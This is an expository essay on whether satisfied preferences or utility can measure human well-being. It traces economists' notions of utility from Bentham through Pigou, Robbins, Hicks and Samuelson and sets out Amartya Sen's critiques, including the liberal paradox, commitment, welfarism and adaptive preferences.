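# Can satisfied preferences or utility stand in for human well-being? The critiques of Amartya Sen and Robert Lane

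## How economists came to equate welfare with satisfied preference, 1789 to the 1950s

Welfare economics is the branch of economics that ranks policies, institutions and distributions of goods by how well people live under them. Its practitioners therefore need an account of well-being, or welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for her. By the 1950s, most of them held that a person is better off the more closely the world matches her preferences, and that her choices show what those preferences are. A preference can be satisfied in this sense without any feeling of satisfaction. If a woman wants her brother to recover from an illness and he does, her preference is satisfied even if the news never reaches her.

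Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected to equating welfare with satisfied preference because badly deprived people may come to want very little and be content when they get it. Robert E. Lane, a political scientist at Yale, objected that people in rich market societies kept getting more of what they paid for but grew no happier. Economists had reached the position both men attacked over a century and a half, and had better reasons for it than its critics sometimes acknowledged.

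### Three meanings of utility

Economists took the word "utility" from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, whose *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* was printed in 1780 and published in 1789. He defined utility as the property in an object by which it tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", all of which he treated as the same thing for his purposes. For Bentham, something is in a person's interest when it adds to the sum of her pleasures or reduces the sum of her pains. The interest of a community is the sum of its members' interests, and a government should act to increase it. This presupposes that pleasures have sizes that can be added up within a life and then across lives. It also requires a very broad notion of pleasure, as Sen pointed out in *The Standard of Living* (1985).

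A century later, Alfred Marshall tied utility to desire in his *Principles of Economics* (1890). He argued that we cannot measure a desire directly but can observe the price a person is willing to pay to fulfil it.

Arthur Cecil Pigou, Marshall's successor at Cambridge, kept both feeling and desire in his account of economic welfare, but treated desire as evidence of satisfaction. He never claimed that economics covered the whole of a good life. Aldrich (2023), in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend*, quotes him using "welfare" in 1912 to mean the same as "good", with economic welfare as the part that arises from earning and spending the national income. For that part, Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, identified a person's welfare with his satisfactions. He wrote that these are not simply pleasures, since people desire things other than pleasure, and that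 they do not vary strictly with the strength of desire, since people mistakenly want things that disappoint them. In a passage that Sen quotes, he thought it fair to suppose that people desire most commodities in proportion to the satisfaction they expect from them. He made one large exception for future satisfactions, which people do not see clearly.

Pigou also noticed that more money may not bring more satisfaction. He imagined two undergraduates of the same temperament touring the Continent, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels, each long used to his own circumstances. He asked whether there was any reason to suppose that the rich one had a better time. He concluded that above a certain moderate income, further increases probably make no significant difference to economic welfare in the long run. He saw no conflict between this and the fact that, at any given moment,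 a man prefers to have more. So in 1951 the leading figure of the older welfare economics already held that getting what they prefer may not make people more satisfied.

The American economist Paul Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that did not rely on mental states. In a 1938 article, which Isaac quotes in his lecture notes, Samuelson hoped to free the theory of consumer behaviour from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept". His method, known as revealed preference, starts from purchases. If a shopper could have afforded basket B and took basket A, her choice reveals that she prefers A to B. If she is consistent, she will never take B while A is within her budget. Utility then becomes a number that economists assign to each basket, with higher numbers for preferred baskets. Later economists kept this meaning. Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, define a person's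 lifetime utility as the extent to which she gets what she wants, where her choices indicate what she wants. They include things she cares about that happen after her death, when she can no longer feel anything.

The meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same life. In an example from Sen, with figures added here for clarity, a woman prefers basket B to basket A in both of two years but enjoys everything less in the second. In the first year she has A, which gives her 9 units of enjoyment; B would have given her 10. In the second she has B, which gives her 5; A would have given her 4. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that a person's real income is higher for whichever batch of goods stands higher on her preference map, and by that test her second year is better, even though her enjoyment fell from 9 to 5.

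### Numbers that only rank

Samuelson could discard the mental states because other economists had already shown how little the theory of prices depended on them. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, Hicks and Allen (1934) credited the discovery to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and worked out its consequences. If we know how much utility a person would get from every possible collection of goods, we can work out her scale of preferences, which shows how she ranks the collections and between which she is indifferent. But we can't work out her utilities from her scale of preferences, because any set of numbers that rises as she moves to preferred positions will represent the same scale. Five successive positions might get 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. In symbols, if a function *u* represents her preferences, so does *f*(*u*) for every strictly increasing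 *f*.

If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, an economist may score water, tea and coffee as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 20, 21. The step from water to tea is as big as the step from tea to coffee in the first set of numbers, and nineteen times as big in the second. Her purchases cannot show which set is right, because both rank the drinks in the same order. A scale is *ordinal* if only the order of its numbers carries information, and *cardinal* if the size of the gaps does too, as on a thermometer. If utility is ordinal, the question of how much better off she is with coffee has no answer. Comparing different people's scores is also meaningless, since Ann's 21 and Ben's 3 could each be any other number.

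Price theory survived this quite well. Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good, with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a small unit of another. If two apples exactly make up for one lost egg, the rate is two apples per egg. A shopper facing fixed prices does best when this rate equals the ratio of the two prices, and economists can state this condition without saying how much she enjoys either good.

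If a person's choices among lotteries are consistent in certain ways, an economist can find a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Its curvature describes how she treats risk, but Kimball and Willis caution that it does not show how to add her utility to anyone else's.

Giving up comparisons of satisfaction between people mattered more for policy. In the preface to *The Economics of Welfare* (1920, third edition 1928), Pigou had argued, with many qualifications, that economic welfare is likely to be greater when national income is larger and when the poor receive a larger absolute share of it. Robbins (1932), a professor at the London School of Economics, argued that economists must take people's scales of valuation as given. He also denied that one person can measure by introspection what goes on in another's mind. In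 his view, the claim that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one raises total satisfaction is therefore an ethical postulate, not a finding of economics.

Prevailing ideas supported him. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) connects the change with the logical positivists, philosophers who from the 1920s held that a statement has meaning only if observation can confirm it, and cites Samuelson as the starkest example among economists. In 1947 he wrote that an assumption is meaningless if it places no restriction on the data.

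Pigou conceded in 1951 that satisfactions cannot be measured, but still held that they can be compared. He argued that we can judge one satisfaction to be greater than another, or even one gap between satisfactions to be greater than another, without any units. To compare satisfactions between people, he argued from analogy. Groups of people who are much alike in everything we can test are probably much alike in the rest, so the same goods will presumably give similar satisfaction to representative citizens of Birmingham and of Leeds. He admitted that he could not prove this, but observed that nobody can prove that other people exist either, and everyone is sure that they do. His argument seems right as a description of how people reason in practice, though it falls short of what Robbins was demanding of a science. Robbins himself, in a 1938 comment on *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*,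 described the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod as very slender.

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman used the difficulty of comparing people's preferences to argue against equating well-being with satisfied preference. He claimed that the only way to compare two people's preferences is to score each person's best outcome as 1 and worst as 0. He considered this rule unfair, and argued that an account of well-being is untenable if it permits no ethically acceptable comparison. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects his argument that no other rule is available. She adds that his demand for acceptable comparisons, if sound, would also rule out other plausible conceptions of the good.

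### Policy without comparing people

If nobody can add one person's utility to another's, it is hard to see what an economist may recommend. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. An investigator might throw them away and use his own, deciding for himself what is good for society, an approach Hicks thought fit for prophets and social reformers. Or the investigator might average the readings, as Marshall and Pigou had done, but he would then need weights, and Hicks agreed with Robbins that there was no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, even equal weights.

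That left only the cases in which nobody's utility falls. The *Pareto principle*, as Sen defines it, holds that one state of affairs is socially better than another if someone has more utility in it and nobody has less. If two neighbours gladly swap eggs for apples, the swap passes this test. Hicks called an organisation of the economy optimal when no permitted change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. He acknowledged that there are indefinitely many such optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything may be optimal in this sense.

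Applied strictly, the principle would rule out almost every real policy, since any change in prices hurts somebody. Hicks therefore adopted the economist Nicholas Kaldor's suggestion that a reform should also pass the test if the people who gained could compensate those who lost and still come out ahead. He left open whether the gainers should actually pay, which he treated as a question of distribution, but remarked that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation and had left "a roll of victims".

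Economists need sums of money to find out whether compensation is possible, and they went back to Marshall for these. A person's *willingness to pay* for something is the most she would give up to have it. Hicks used a related idea, the compensation that consumers would need to be as well off as before if a product disappeared, and stressed that it requires neither a measure of utility nor a comparison between people. Suppose that 300 villagers would each pay up to £20 for a footbridge that costs £5,000. Their total of £6,000 exceeds the cost, so they could split the cost and all gain. But a rich household may offer more than a poor one for the same benefit simply because it will miss the money less. Hicks complained that Marshall and Pigou had ignored this difference in what a pound is worth to rich and poor when they added up their totals. An economist who adds up willingness to pay and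 treats the total as a quantity of welfare is making the comparison between people that Robbins ruled out, and is giving more weight to the rich.

### From choice to welfare

To get from a shopper's basket to a claim about her welfare takes an argument, which economists seldom wrote out in full:

1. What a person chooses reveals what she prefers.
2. What she prefers is what she judges to be best for herself, and she judges with good information.
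3. Therefore she is better off the more fully her preferences are satisfied.

The theory of demand needs only the first line. An economist who wants to predict umbrella sales doesn't need to know whether umbrellas are good for people. Conclusions about welfare depend on the second line, which is a claim about human psychology that no theorem about indifference curves supports. Pigou had already weakened it by noting that a choice shows only which satisfaction a person *expects* to be greater. He also mentioned the parent who chooses between the satisfactions of two sons, a choice that need not reflect the parent's own good at all.

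If people judge well what is good for them, their preferences are good evidence of their welfare, much as a competent doctor's opinion is good evidence of a patient's health. But this does not show that welfare consists in satisfied preference. Pigou held roughly the view that preferences are evidence of welfare. Many later economists wrote as if satisfied preference were welfare itself, a stronger claim that faces different objections.

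The argument is attractive partly because choices are observable, and prices reflect millions of them, whereas satisfactions are private. Relying on choices also means deferring to people's judgement about their own lives, which mattered a good deal in the 1930s. In the same book Robbins remarked that if you scratch a would-be planner "you usually find a would-be dictator". And an economist can help a monk and a gambler each get more of what he prefers without ranking their ways of life. Hicks wanted a welfare economics that liberals and socialists, Christians and pagans could all accept, and it is not obvious what other approach could have provided one.

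Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three families. *Hedonists*, such as Bentham, hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. *Desire theorists* hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it. The economists' equation of welfare with satisfied preference is a theory of this kind, though most philosophers who defend desire theories count only the desires a person would have if she were informed and thinking clearly. *Objective-list* theorists hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. Their approach requires someone to decide what belongs on the list, which Robbins and Hicks did not want economists to do.

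## Sen's case against judging by utility alone, 1970 to 1979

In 1970 Sen argued that the Pareto principle conflicts with even a very small amount of personal liberty. Under this principle, one state of affairs is better than another if everyone prefers it. It was the main ethical judgement left to economists after they gave up comparing satisfactions between people, and few thought it controversial. Over the next decade Sen also questioned whether people's choices show what is good for them, and whether utilities, however well measured, contain enough information to judge a society.

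### The liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) began with a common complaint against majority rule. If you want pink walls in your house, and nothing else in society depends on it, you should be able to have them even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Sen turned this thought into a weak condition called minimal liberalism. It requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of alternatives, such as pink walls and white walls, that society ranks as that person does.

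Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that a British jury had cleared of obscenity ten years earlier. There are two potential readers, usually called Prude and Lewd, and three possible outcomes: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude have to read it.

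| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Society now has to rank the outcomes:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or leaves it on the shelf is Prude's own business. He prefers to leave it, so society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or leaves it on the shelf is Lewd's own business. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
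3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". By the Pareto principle, society must rank them that way too.

The rankings form a cycle. Society ranks Prude reading the book above Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Whatever society picks, it ranks some other outcome higher. Sen proved more generally that no method that gives society a best option for every possible set of individual preferences can satisfy both minimal liberalism and the Pareto principle.

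Prude's first preference is that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. A passage quoted in *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, misdescribes the case by calling Prude's reading the book the pair's "joint first preference", which would leave no puzzle if it were true.

If the Pareto principle goes wrong here, it is because it depends only on the fact that both men rank one outcome above another, and not on what their preferences are about. Each man's ranking depends partly on his views about what the other should read, which a liberal would say are none of his business. Sen presented the result as a dilemma in which taking the Pareto principle seriously may mean giving up some liberal values, and holding liberal values may mean rejecting what everybody prefers.

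In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a way out, which was to let Prude give up his right. If Prude insists on leaving the book unread, Lewd will use his own right and read it. Prude likes that outcome least, so he does better by not insisting. On Gibbard's proposal, a person's right over a pair of alternatives lapses when using it would set off a chain of other people's rights and unanimous preferences that leaves him no better off than if he had never used it. Prude's right therefore lapses, which breaks the circle, and he reads the book. The Pareto principle survives, and Prude loses nothing he would have wanted to keep. In effect, Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to.

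Sen answered in later papers that such a deal would be hard to enforce without destroying the liberty it was meant to respect. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude does best by not reading it either and pretending that he has. To enforce the deal, somebody would have to watch Prude and check that he was really reading.

Sen also questioned whether the two men would want the deal. Lewd may like the idea of Prude reading Lawrence and still think that what Prude reads is Prude's own business. If so, he does not want society to act on his preference, and he won't bargain over it. We cannot tell from a list of rankings whether Lewd thinks this way.

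Gibbard shows that liberty and unanimity can coexist when people are willing to make deals based on their meddlesome preferences. This helps the Pareto principle less than it seems to, since the outcome is acceptable because Prude agreed to it. An official who forced the book on him, citing both men's rankings, would bring about the same outcome as the deal. Our objection to the official depends on how the outcome came about, as well as how each man ranks it.

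Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, proposed in the same year that rights should not enter into society's ranking. Rights would instead settle certain matters, and society would rank only the possibilities that remain. This removes the circle. But if each man decides for himself whether to read the book, Prude declines and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred Prude to read it. The outcome of their free choices therefore still violates the Pareto principle.

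### Sympathy and commitment

Lewd's ranking mixes what he would enjoy with what he would like to happen to someone else. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) asked how much we can learn about a person's welfare from any ranking drawn from that person's choices.

He traced the usual assumption, that self-interest alone moves every agent, to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called it the first principle of economics in 1881. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general. He thought the typical man of his century was an "impure egoist", but used the principle because he considered it close enough to the truth in war and trade. Later economists made it true by definition when they adopted revealed preference. If your utility is only a number that represents your choices, you will seem to be maximising it as long as you choose consistently, whether you are a miser, a saint or a revolutionary.

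Sen objected that this approach presumes too little, because we have evidence about people's welfare besides their choices, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

Sen explained the other considerations by distinguishing *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing that others are being tortured makes you feel sick, that is sympathy, because your own welfare depends on theirs. If it does not make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen originally defined acting from commitment as choosing something you believe will leave you with less welfare than another available option.

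Suppose two women each give £50 to a group that campaigns against torture. The first had been lying awake over the news reports and sleeps better after giving, so her welfare rises from 6 to 8. The second sleeps well either way and gives because she thinks she ought to. She has to go without a weekend away that she was looking forward to, and her welfare falls from 8 to 7. An economist who sees only the two donations will record that each woman preferred to give. If he treats satisfied preference as welfare, he will wrongly record a gain for the second woman as well as the first.

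Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and he takes the large apple. The first boy is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" asks the other. "That's what you've got." If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure in the large one would have pleased him more than eating it himself, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple because he thought good manners required it. In that case, his choice would not have shown which apple he would have enjoyed more.

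*Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) quotes Sen's statement that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Sympathy does not drive this wedge. Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure, and helping them may serve her own utility. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, warns against reading too much into this, since a woman who visits a sick friend may expect to feel better afterwards without going for that reason. Sympathy also need not lead to action, since one can be glad of a friend's recovery without having helped to bring it about.

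Peacock also argues that the chooser's reason, rather than the expected effect on the chooser's own welfare, distinguishes commitment from sympathy. This seems right, and it makes commitment harder to detect. A man who keeps a promise because he promised may find that keeping it was also the most pleasant thing to do. He still acted from commitment, and would have kept the promise even if doing so had made him miserable. His choice matched his welfare, but we cannot infer one from the other.

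Economists can reply that the theory of choice doesn't require preferences to be selfish. If a woman cares about ending torture, we can include that in her preferences along with her taste for weekends away, and her donation will again maximise her utility. This works in theory, because some set of numbers will represent whatever a consistent person chooses, and those numbers may predict what she does next.

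But the reply gives up a premise that welfare economics needed to infer welfare from choice, namely that a person prefers what she judges to be best *for herself*. Once her preferences include her duties, principles and causes, that premise is false, and satisfying her preferences no longer measures how well her life is going. A single preference ranking can both explain all of a person's choices and track her welfare only if she never acts from commitment.

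Sen thought that a single ranking was too poor a description of a person. It has to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices, as if these could never differ. He thought that someone for whom they never differed would be consistent but rather stupid, and *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his description of such a person as "close to being a social moron". The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one for her own interests and one for her impartial moral judgements. Sen pointed out that we still cannot tell from these rankings what she will do when they conflict. He suggested that people also rank their rankings, for example when someone wishes he liked vegetarian food more.

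How much this matters depends on the choice. Commitment probably has little effect on the demand for umbrellas, so an economist who infers welfare from umbrella sales may not be far wrong. It has more effect on what people will pay for things that benefit everyone. Some of the villagers who would each pay £20 for a footbridge may never intend to cross it and offer the money because they think everybody should contribute. Their offers are good evidence that they support the bridge, but not that it would make their own lives £20 better.

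### Dividing an income between two people

In his 1979 papers, Sen argues that it would not be enough for economists to stop relying on choices and go back to measuring happiness, or the fulfilment of people's desires for their own lives. He argues that this would be true even if they could measure these perfectly and compare the results between people.

Sen called the view he opposed *welfarism*. It holds that we can judge how good a state of affairs is entirely by the utilities of the people in it. Utilitarianism adds that we should judge those utilities by their sum and choose whatever has the best consequences. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing that we should choose by consequences, so his targets were welfarism and the use of the sum.

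Sen's (1979) Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?*, starts with the sum of utilities. Two people, A and B, have a fixed income to divide. A has a disability and gets half as much utility as B from any given income. Sen gave no formula, but as an illustration, let the total income be 100 units, and let an income of *y* give A a utility of √*y* and B a utility of 2√*y*. Both then get less utility from each extra unit of income as their incomes rise.

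To make the sum as large as possible, we should move income to whoever gains more from the next unit until both would gain the same. The next unit is worth 1/(2√*y*) to A and 1/√*y* to B. These are equal when B has four times A's income, so A gets 20 and B gets 80. To give them equal utility, A's √*y* must equal B's 2√*y*, so A must have four times B's income.

| Rule | A's income | B's income | A's utility | B's utility | Sum |
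|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Equal utility | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

A's disability means that he gets less utility from any given income, and under the utilitarian rule he receives a smaller income for that reason. Sen noted that this need not be true of disabled people in general. If an extra pound did more for A than for B at equal incomes, for example because it paid for a wheelchair, utilitarians would give A more, but Sen argued that nothing in the theory guarantees this.

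Utilitarians have a serious defence, which is that they are the ones who treat A and B as equals. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that "giving equal weight to the equal interests of all the parties" leads to utilitarianism. On his view, to decide what is right, I should imagine myself in each person's position in turn and care equally about what happens to me in each. If A and B start with equal incomes, moving a unit of income from A to B gives B more utility than it takes from A. If we refuse to move it, we treat A's smaller interest as if it mattered more than B's larger one because it is A's. Harsanyi thought that only utilitarians avoid "unfair discrimination" between equally urgent needs of different people.

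Harsanyi also argued from impartial choice. In his argument, you must pick one of the three divisions before you know whether you will be A or B, with an even chance of being either. Your expected utility is then half the sum of their utilities. That is 11.2 for the division with the largest sum, 10.6 for equal incomes and 8.9 for equal utility. If you want the best prospect for yourself, you will choose the largest sum, which gives A 20 and B 80.

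Sen replied that this route to utilitarianism meets little resistance when it "says so little". We can set each person's utility scale so that equal gains always have equal moral importance, or so that the numbers match what people would choose behind such a veil of ignorance. Utilitarianism then follows, but the numbers no longer describe how anybody feels. If they do describe something, such as happiness, it is an open question whether equal gains matter equally when one person is already four times as happy as the other. Sen was also unsure what people would choose in such ignorance, and why a selfish gamble should settle what is fair in real life.

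Sen did not dispute that equal interests deserve equal weight, but he argued that the phrase has more than one meaning. It could mean that an equal gain counts equally whoever receives it, or that everyone's interests as a whole should be equally well served. If everyone turned income into utility in the same way, both readings would divide the money equally in this problem. Because people differ, the two readings lead to opposite divisions here. Hare and Harsanyi adopt the first reading without showing that equality requires it.

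Equal utility also has faults as a standard. To rank unequal outcomes as well, Sen considered a rule he called *leximin*, which judges a state by its worst-off person and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off. Leximin also gives A 80 units. But it ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1. Even a tiny gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to any number of people above him, even a billion. Sen considered a more limited rule that gives the worse-off person priority only when a single other person stands to lose. But given two conditions that economists commonly impose on such rules, the limited rule implies the full one. Roughly, we can break a change that harms a million people into a million steps, each of which affects only the worst-off person and one other.

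A mixture of the two rules, giving some weight to A's low utility and some to how much B would gain, might avoid both sets of faults, but it would still take no account of why A gets so little from his income. Suppose the reason is a taste for champagne and caviar, and A has no disability. The figures in the table stay the same, so the largest sum still gives him 20, equal utility still gives him 80, and any mixture still gives him whatever it gave the disabled man. Most people would think that the two cases differ, but no rule based only on utilities can treat them differently.

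### What utilities leave out

John Rawls had made a similar point about pleasure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Gilardone's *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* describes Rawls as a constant reference for Sen in getting beyond utilitarianism. Rawls imagined people who enjoy seeing others with less liberty than themselves because it raises their self-respect. A utilitarian must count this enjoyment according to its intensity, like any other. Rawls held that it is wrong in itself and should count for nothing, because it depends on violating a principle of equal liberty that everyone would have accepted in a fair agreement.

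Sen noticed that the argument works even if the bigot's pleasure isn't wrong and has some value, as long as it counts for less than an equally strong pleasure in food or work. Welfarists can't allow even this, because they have to weigh pleasures by their strength alone. Changing how they combine utilities doesn't help them either. The example is as awkward for leximin as for the sum, because leximin puts the bigots' pleasure first if they are the worst-off people in their society.

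In *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements*, another of the 1979 papers, Sen constructed a case in which the utilities are exactly the same and the morals are not. It has three states, for which the following figures will do:

- One person is hungry and another has plenty to eat. Their utilities are 4 and 10.
- The well-fed person has to hand over some of his food. Their utilities are now 7 and 8.
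- Nobody hands over any food, but the hungry person, who is a sadist, is allowed to torture the well-fed one. He enjoys it a good deal, and his victim is resilient. Their utilities are again 7 and 8.

Many people would think that sharing the food improves on the original state. A welfarist who agrees must also say that the torture improves on it by exactly as much, because the utilities are the same in both cases. This holds whether he adds the utilities, judges by the lower one or combines them in a more complex way. To judge the two cases differently, he needs information other than the utilities.

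Harsanyi answered by excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice before adding up utilities. He argued that utilitarians respect people's preferences out of goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards a man does not oblige us to help him hurt his neighbours. This gives the right result in both Rawls's case and Sen's, and it may well be the best reply a utilitarian can make. But we have to know where a pleasure came from to exclude it, and a theory that sorts pleasures by their source is no longer welfarism in Sen's sense, so Harsanyi concedes the point in dispute.

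Hare would not have conceded this, because he distrusted the use of extraordinary examples. He thought our horror of torture comes from an upbringing that prepared us for the real world, where torture does not combine modest suffering with a net gain in happiness. Utilitarians should be glad that people have such feelings, he thought, but should not expect them to be reliable guides to cases that never happen. This is a fair warning about examples of sadists with resilient victims, but it has less force against ordinary examples. Sen observed that a woman who demands the same pay as the men beside her may say simply that she is doing the same work. Her claim need not depend on her being less happy than they are, and he found it hard to believe that everyone who makes such claims is really making an indirect point about welfare.

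### Two claims about well-being

Sen made two separate claims in these papers. The first is that utility is not the same as well-being. A person who is hungry, cold or oppressed may be badly off in ways that her pleasures and fulfilled desires do not fully reflect. The second is that well-being, however defined, is not all that matters. Exploitation and unequal pay may be wrong even when they lower nobody's well-being.

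Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. An objective-list theorist, who denies that utility is well-being, might still hold that a government should only promote the goods on the list. A hedonist believes that utility is well-being but might still hold that nobody may violate a person's rights to increase pleasure. Both reject welfarism as Sen defined it, but for different reasons. Sen did not go to the opposite extreme on either claim. He criticised Rawls for measuring people's advantage only by goods such as income and liberties, as if their joys and sufferings were irrelevant, and he thought that objective facts about a life could count alongside the person's own tastes.

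Most of Sen's arguments from the 1970s support the claim that well-being is not all that matters. Even if Prude and Lewd are good judges of their own welfare, the liberal will still object to forcing the book on Prude. The bigot who takes pleasure in other people's lack of liberty may really be better off for it, and so may the sadist. None of these cases gives a reason to think that utility is a bad measure of how well someone's life is going. The argument about commitment is relevant to that question, but only when "utility" means a number that represents choices. It is not an objection to the view that well-being is happiness.

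So a defender of utility could accept nearly everything in this section and still hold that happiness, or the fulfilment of desire, is what makes a person's life go well. Sen began to challenge that view near the end of the Stanford lecture, when he returned to the disabled man but supposed that he was as happy as anyone else, because he had a cheerful disposition, expected little, or believed he would be rewarded in heaven. Neither a utilitarian nor a believer in equal utility would then have any reason to give him more than the others, although he could get about no better than before.

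## Sen on pleasure, desire and choice, and the problem of adaptation, from 1985

In March 1985 Sen gave two lectures at Cambridge on the standard of living. In the first he argued that utility, in any of its meanings, cannot measure how well a person lives. Part of his argument generalized his Stanford example of the disabled man who is cheerful because he expects little. People who go without for long enough may stop wanting more, and their contentment is then a poor guide to how well they live. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preference* for a desire or contentment that has shrunk to fit what a person believes she can get.

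### Valuing utility and valuing by utility

We can use utility to judge a life in two ways. We can treat it as what makes the life go well, so that income, health and friends matter only for the utility they bring. Or we can value those things themselves and use the person's utility to decide how much each counts. Sen found both approaches in Pigou, who wrote that the elements of welfare are states of consciousness, but also that a man's real income has grown if he wants the items added to it more than the items taken away.

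The two approaches can disagree even when the person's tastes stay fixed, as they did about the woman who prefers basket B in both years but enjoys everything less in the second. Sen put her case in a general form, without figures. He called the baskets *X*<sub>I</sub> and *X*<sub>II</sub>, after the periods in which she has them, and wrote *U*<sub>I</sub> and *U*<sub>II</sub> for her utility functions in those periods. Her utilities, in descending order, are:

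*U*<sub>I</sub>(*X*<sub>II</sub>)
*U*<sub>I</sub>(*X*<sub>I</sub>)
*U*<sub>II</sub>(*X*<sub>II</sub>)
*U*<sub>II</sub>(*X*<sub>I</sub>)

Both functions rank basket II above basket I, so an economist who uses utility to weigh goods will say that she lives better in period II. But the two middle lines show the utilities she actually had, and her utility was higher in period I, so an economist who values utility itself will say that she lives better in period I.

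If a person's tastes stay fixed, she ranks the baskets of goods the same way in both periods, but everything she owns may still give her less than it used to. This might happen to a woman who moves into a larger flat in the year her closest friend dies, yet that year would count as a good one in statistics of real income.

The example assumes that we can compare her utility across the two periods. This makes sense if utility is pleasure, but not if it is only a number that represents her choices, as in the modern definition. Her choices in the second period show how she ranks the baskets then, not whether she enjoys them less than before. An economist who adopts the modern definition therefore cannot state the claim that she lived better in period I.

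### Pleasure, desire and choice

Utility can mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or choice, and we can either value it or use it to value other things. That gave Sen six combinations to examine.

Sen used "pleasure" in the broad sense that Bentham needed. He accepted that happiness is valuable but denied that it is the only thing of value in a life. His example was a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen could not believe that such a man is doing well just because he is content. A utilitarian might answer that the man is not *really* happy, and build health and freedom into the meaning of "happy", somewhat as the Greeks did with *eudaimonia*. Sen thought this would appeal mainly to someone who had already promised to judge everything by happiness, since the rest of us can value health directly.

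Pleasure is even less suitable for weighing other things, because being pleased is not a judgement about what matters. Sen saw nothing puzzling in a person who says she still values something but has learnt to be happy without it. A refugee may be content in a new country and still think it a great loss that she cannot live in her own.

Sen thought desire was a better measure than pleasure because it is closer to valuing. But he argued that we usually desire things because we value them, and not the other way round. Saying that you want a friendship, for example, doesn't explain why you value it. He allowed a few exceptions, such as satisfying curiosity and making love, in which desire is part of the activity. People can also want something more strongly than they value it, or want it without valuing it at all, as a smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette. It is then hard to see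 why fulfilling the desire should be good for them in itself. Pigou held that desires matter because they are evidence of satisfaction, but that doesn't help someone who has already rejected satisfaction as the measure.

Sen gave more weight to desires when they are someone else's. If my neighbour wants a garden, that is evidence of what she values, and she may suffer if she does not get one. These are good reasons for me to take notice, but I can accept them without believing that her life goes better in proportion to the strength of the desires she satisfies.

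Sen thought that economists had confused choosing with benefiting through "what looks like a definitional trick". He had already argued in *Rational Fools* that people often choose for reasons other than their own good. Choices also give us no way to compare different people's well-being, since each person makes only her own choices. Harsanyi and others had tried to solve this problem by asking people whether they would rather be person *i* or person *j*, but Sen found such imaginary choices hard to interpret.

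Sen concluded that choice fails both as the thing valued and as a way of weighing other things. He gave no separate argument for the first claim, and may not have needed one. A person could not be glad to have more of a number that represents her choices. She may well be glad to have several good options, but then she values freedom, which a utility function doesn't measure because it records only where the chosen option stands in her ranking.

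### How deprivation distorts comparisons

The argument about adaptation applies to both pleasure and desire, and we can set it out in steps:

1. People who are deprived for a long time come to want less and to feel less discontented, because to want what they cannot have brings only disappointment.
2. Their health, nourishment and freedom do not improve when their desires shrink, and these things affect how well they live whatever they feel about them.
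3. So their satisfaction, and the extent to which they get what they want, overstate how well they live.
4. People with better prospects have not cut back their desires in the same way. So if we compare people by satisfaction or fulfilled desire, the gap between the deprived and the fortunate will look smaller than it is.

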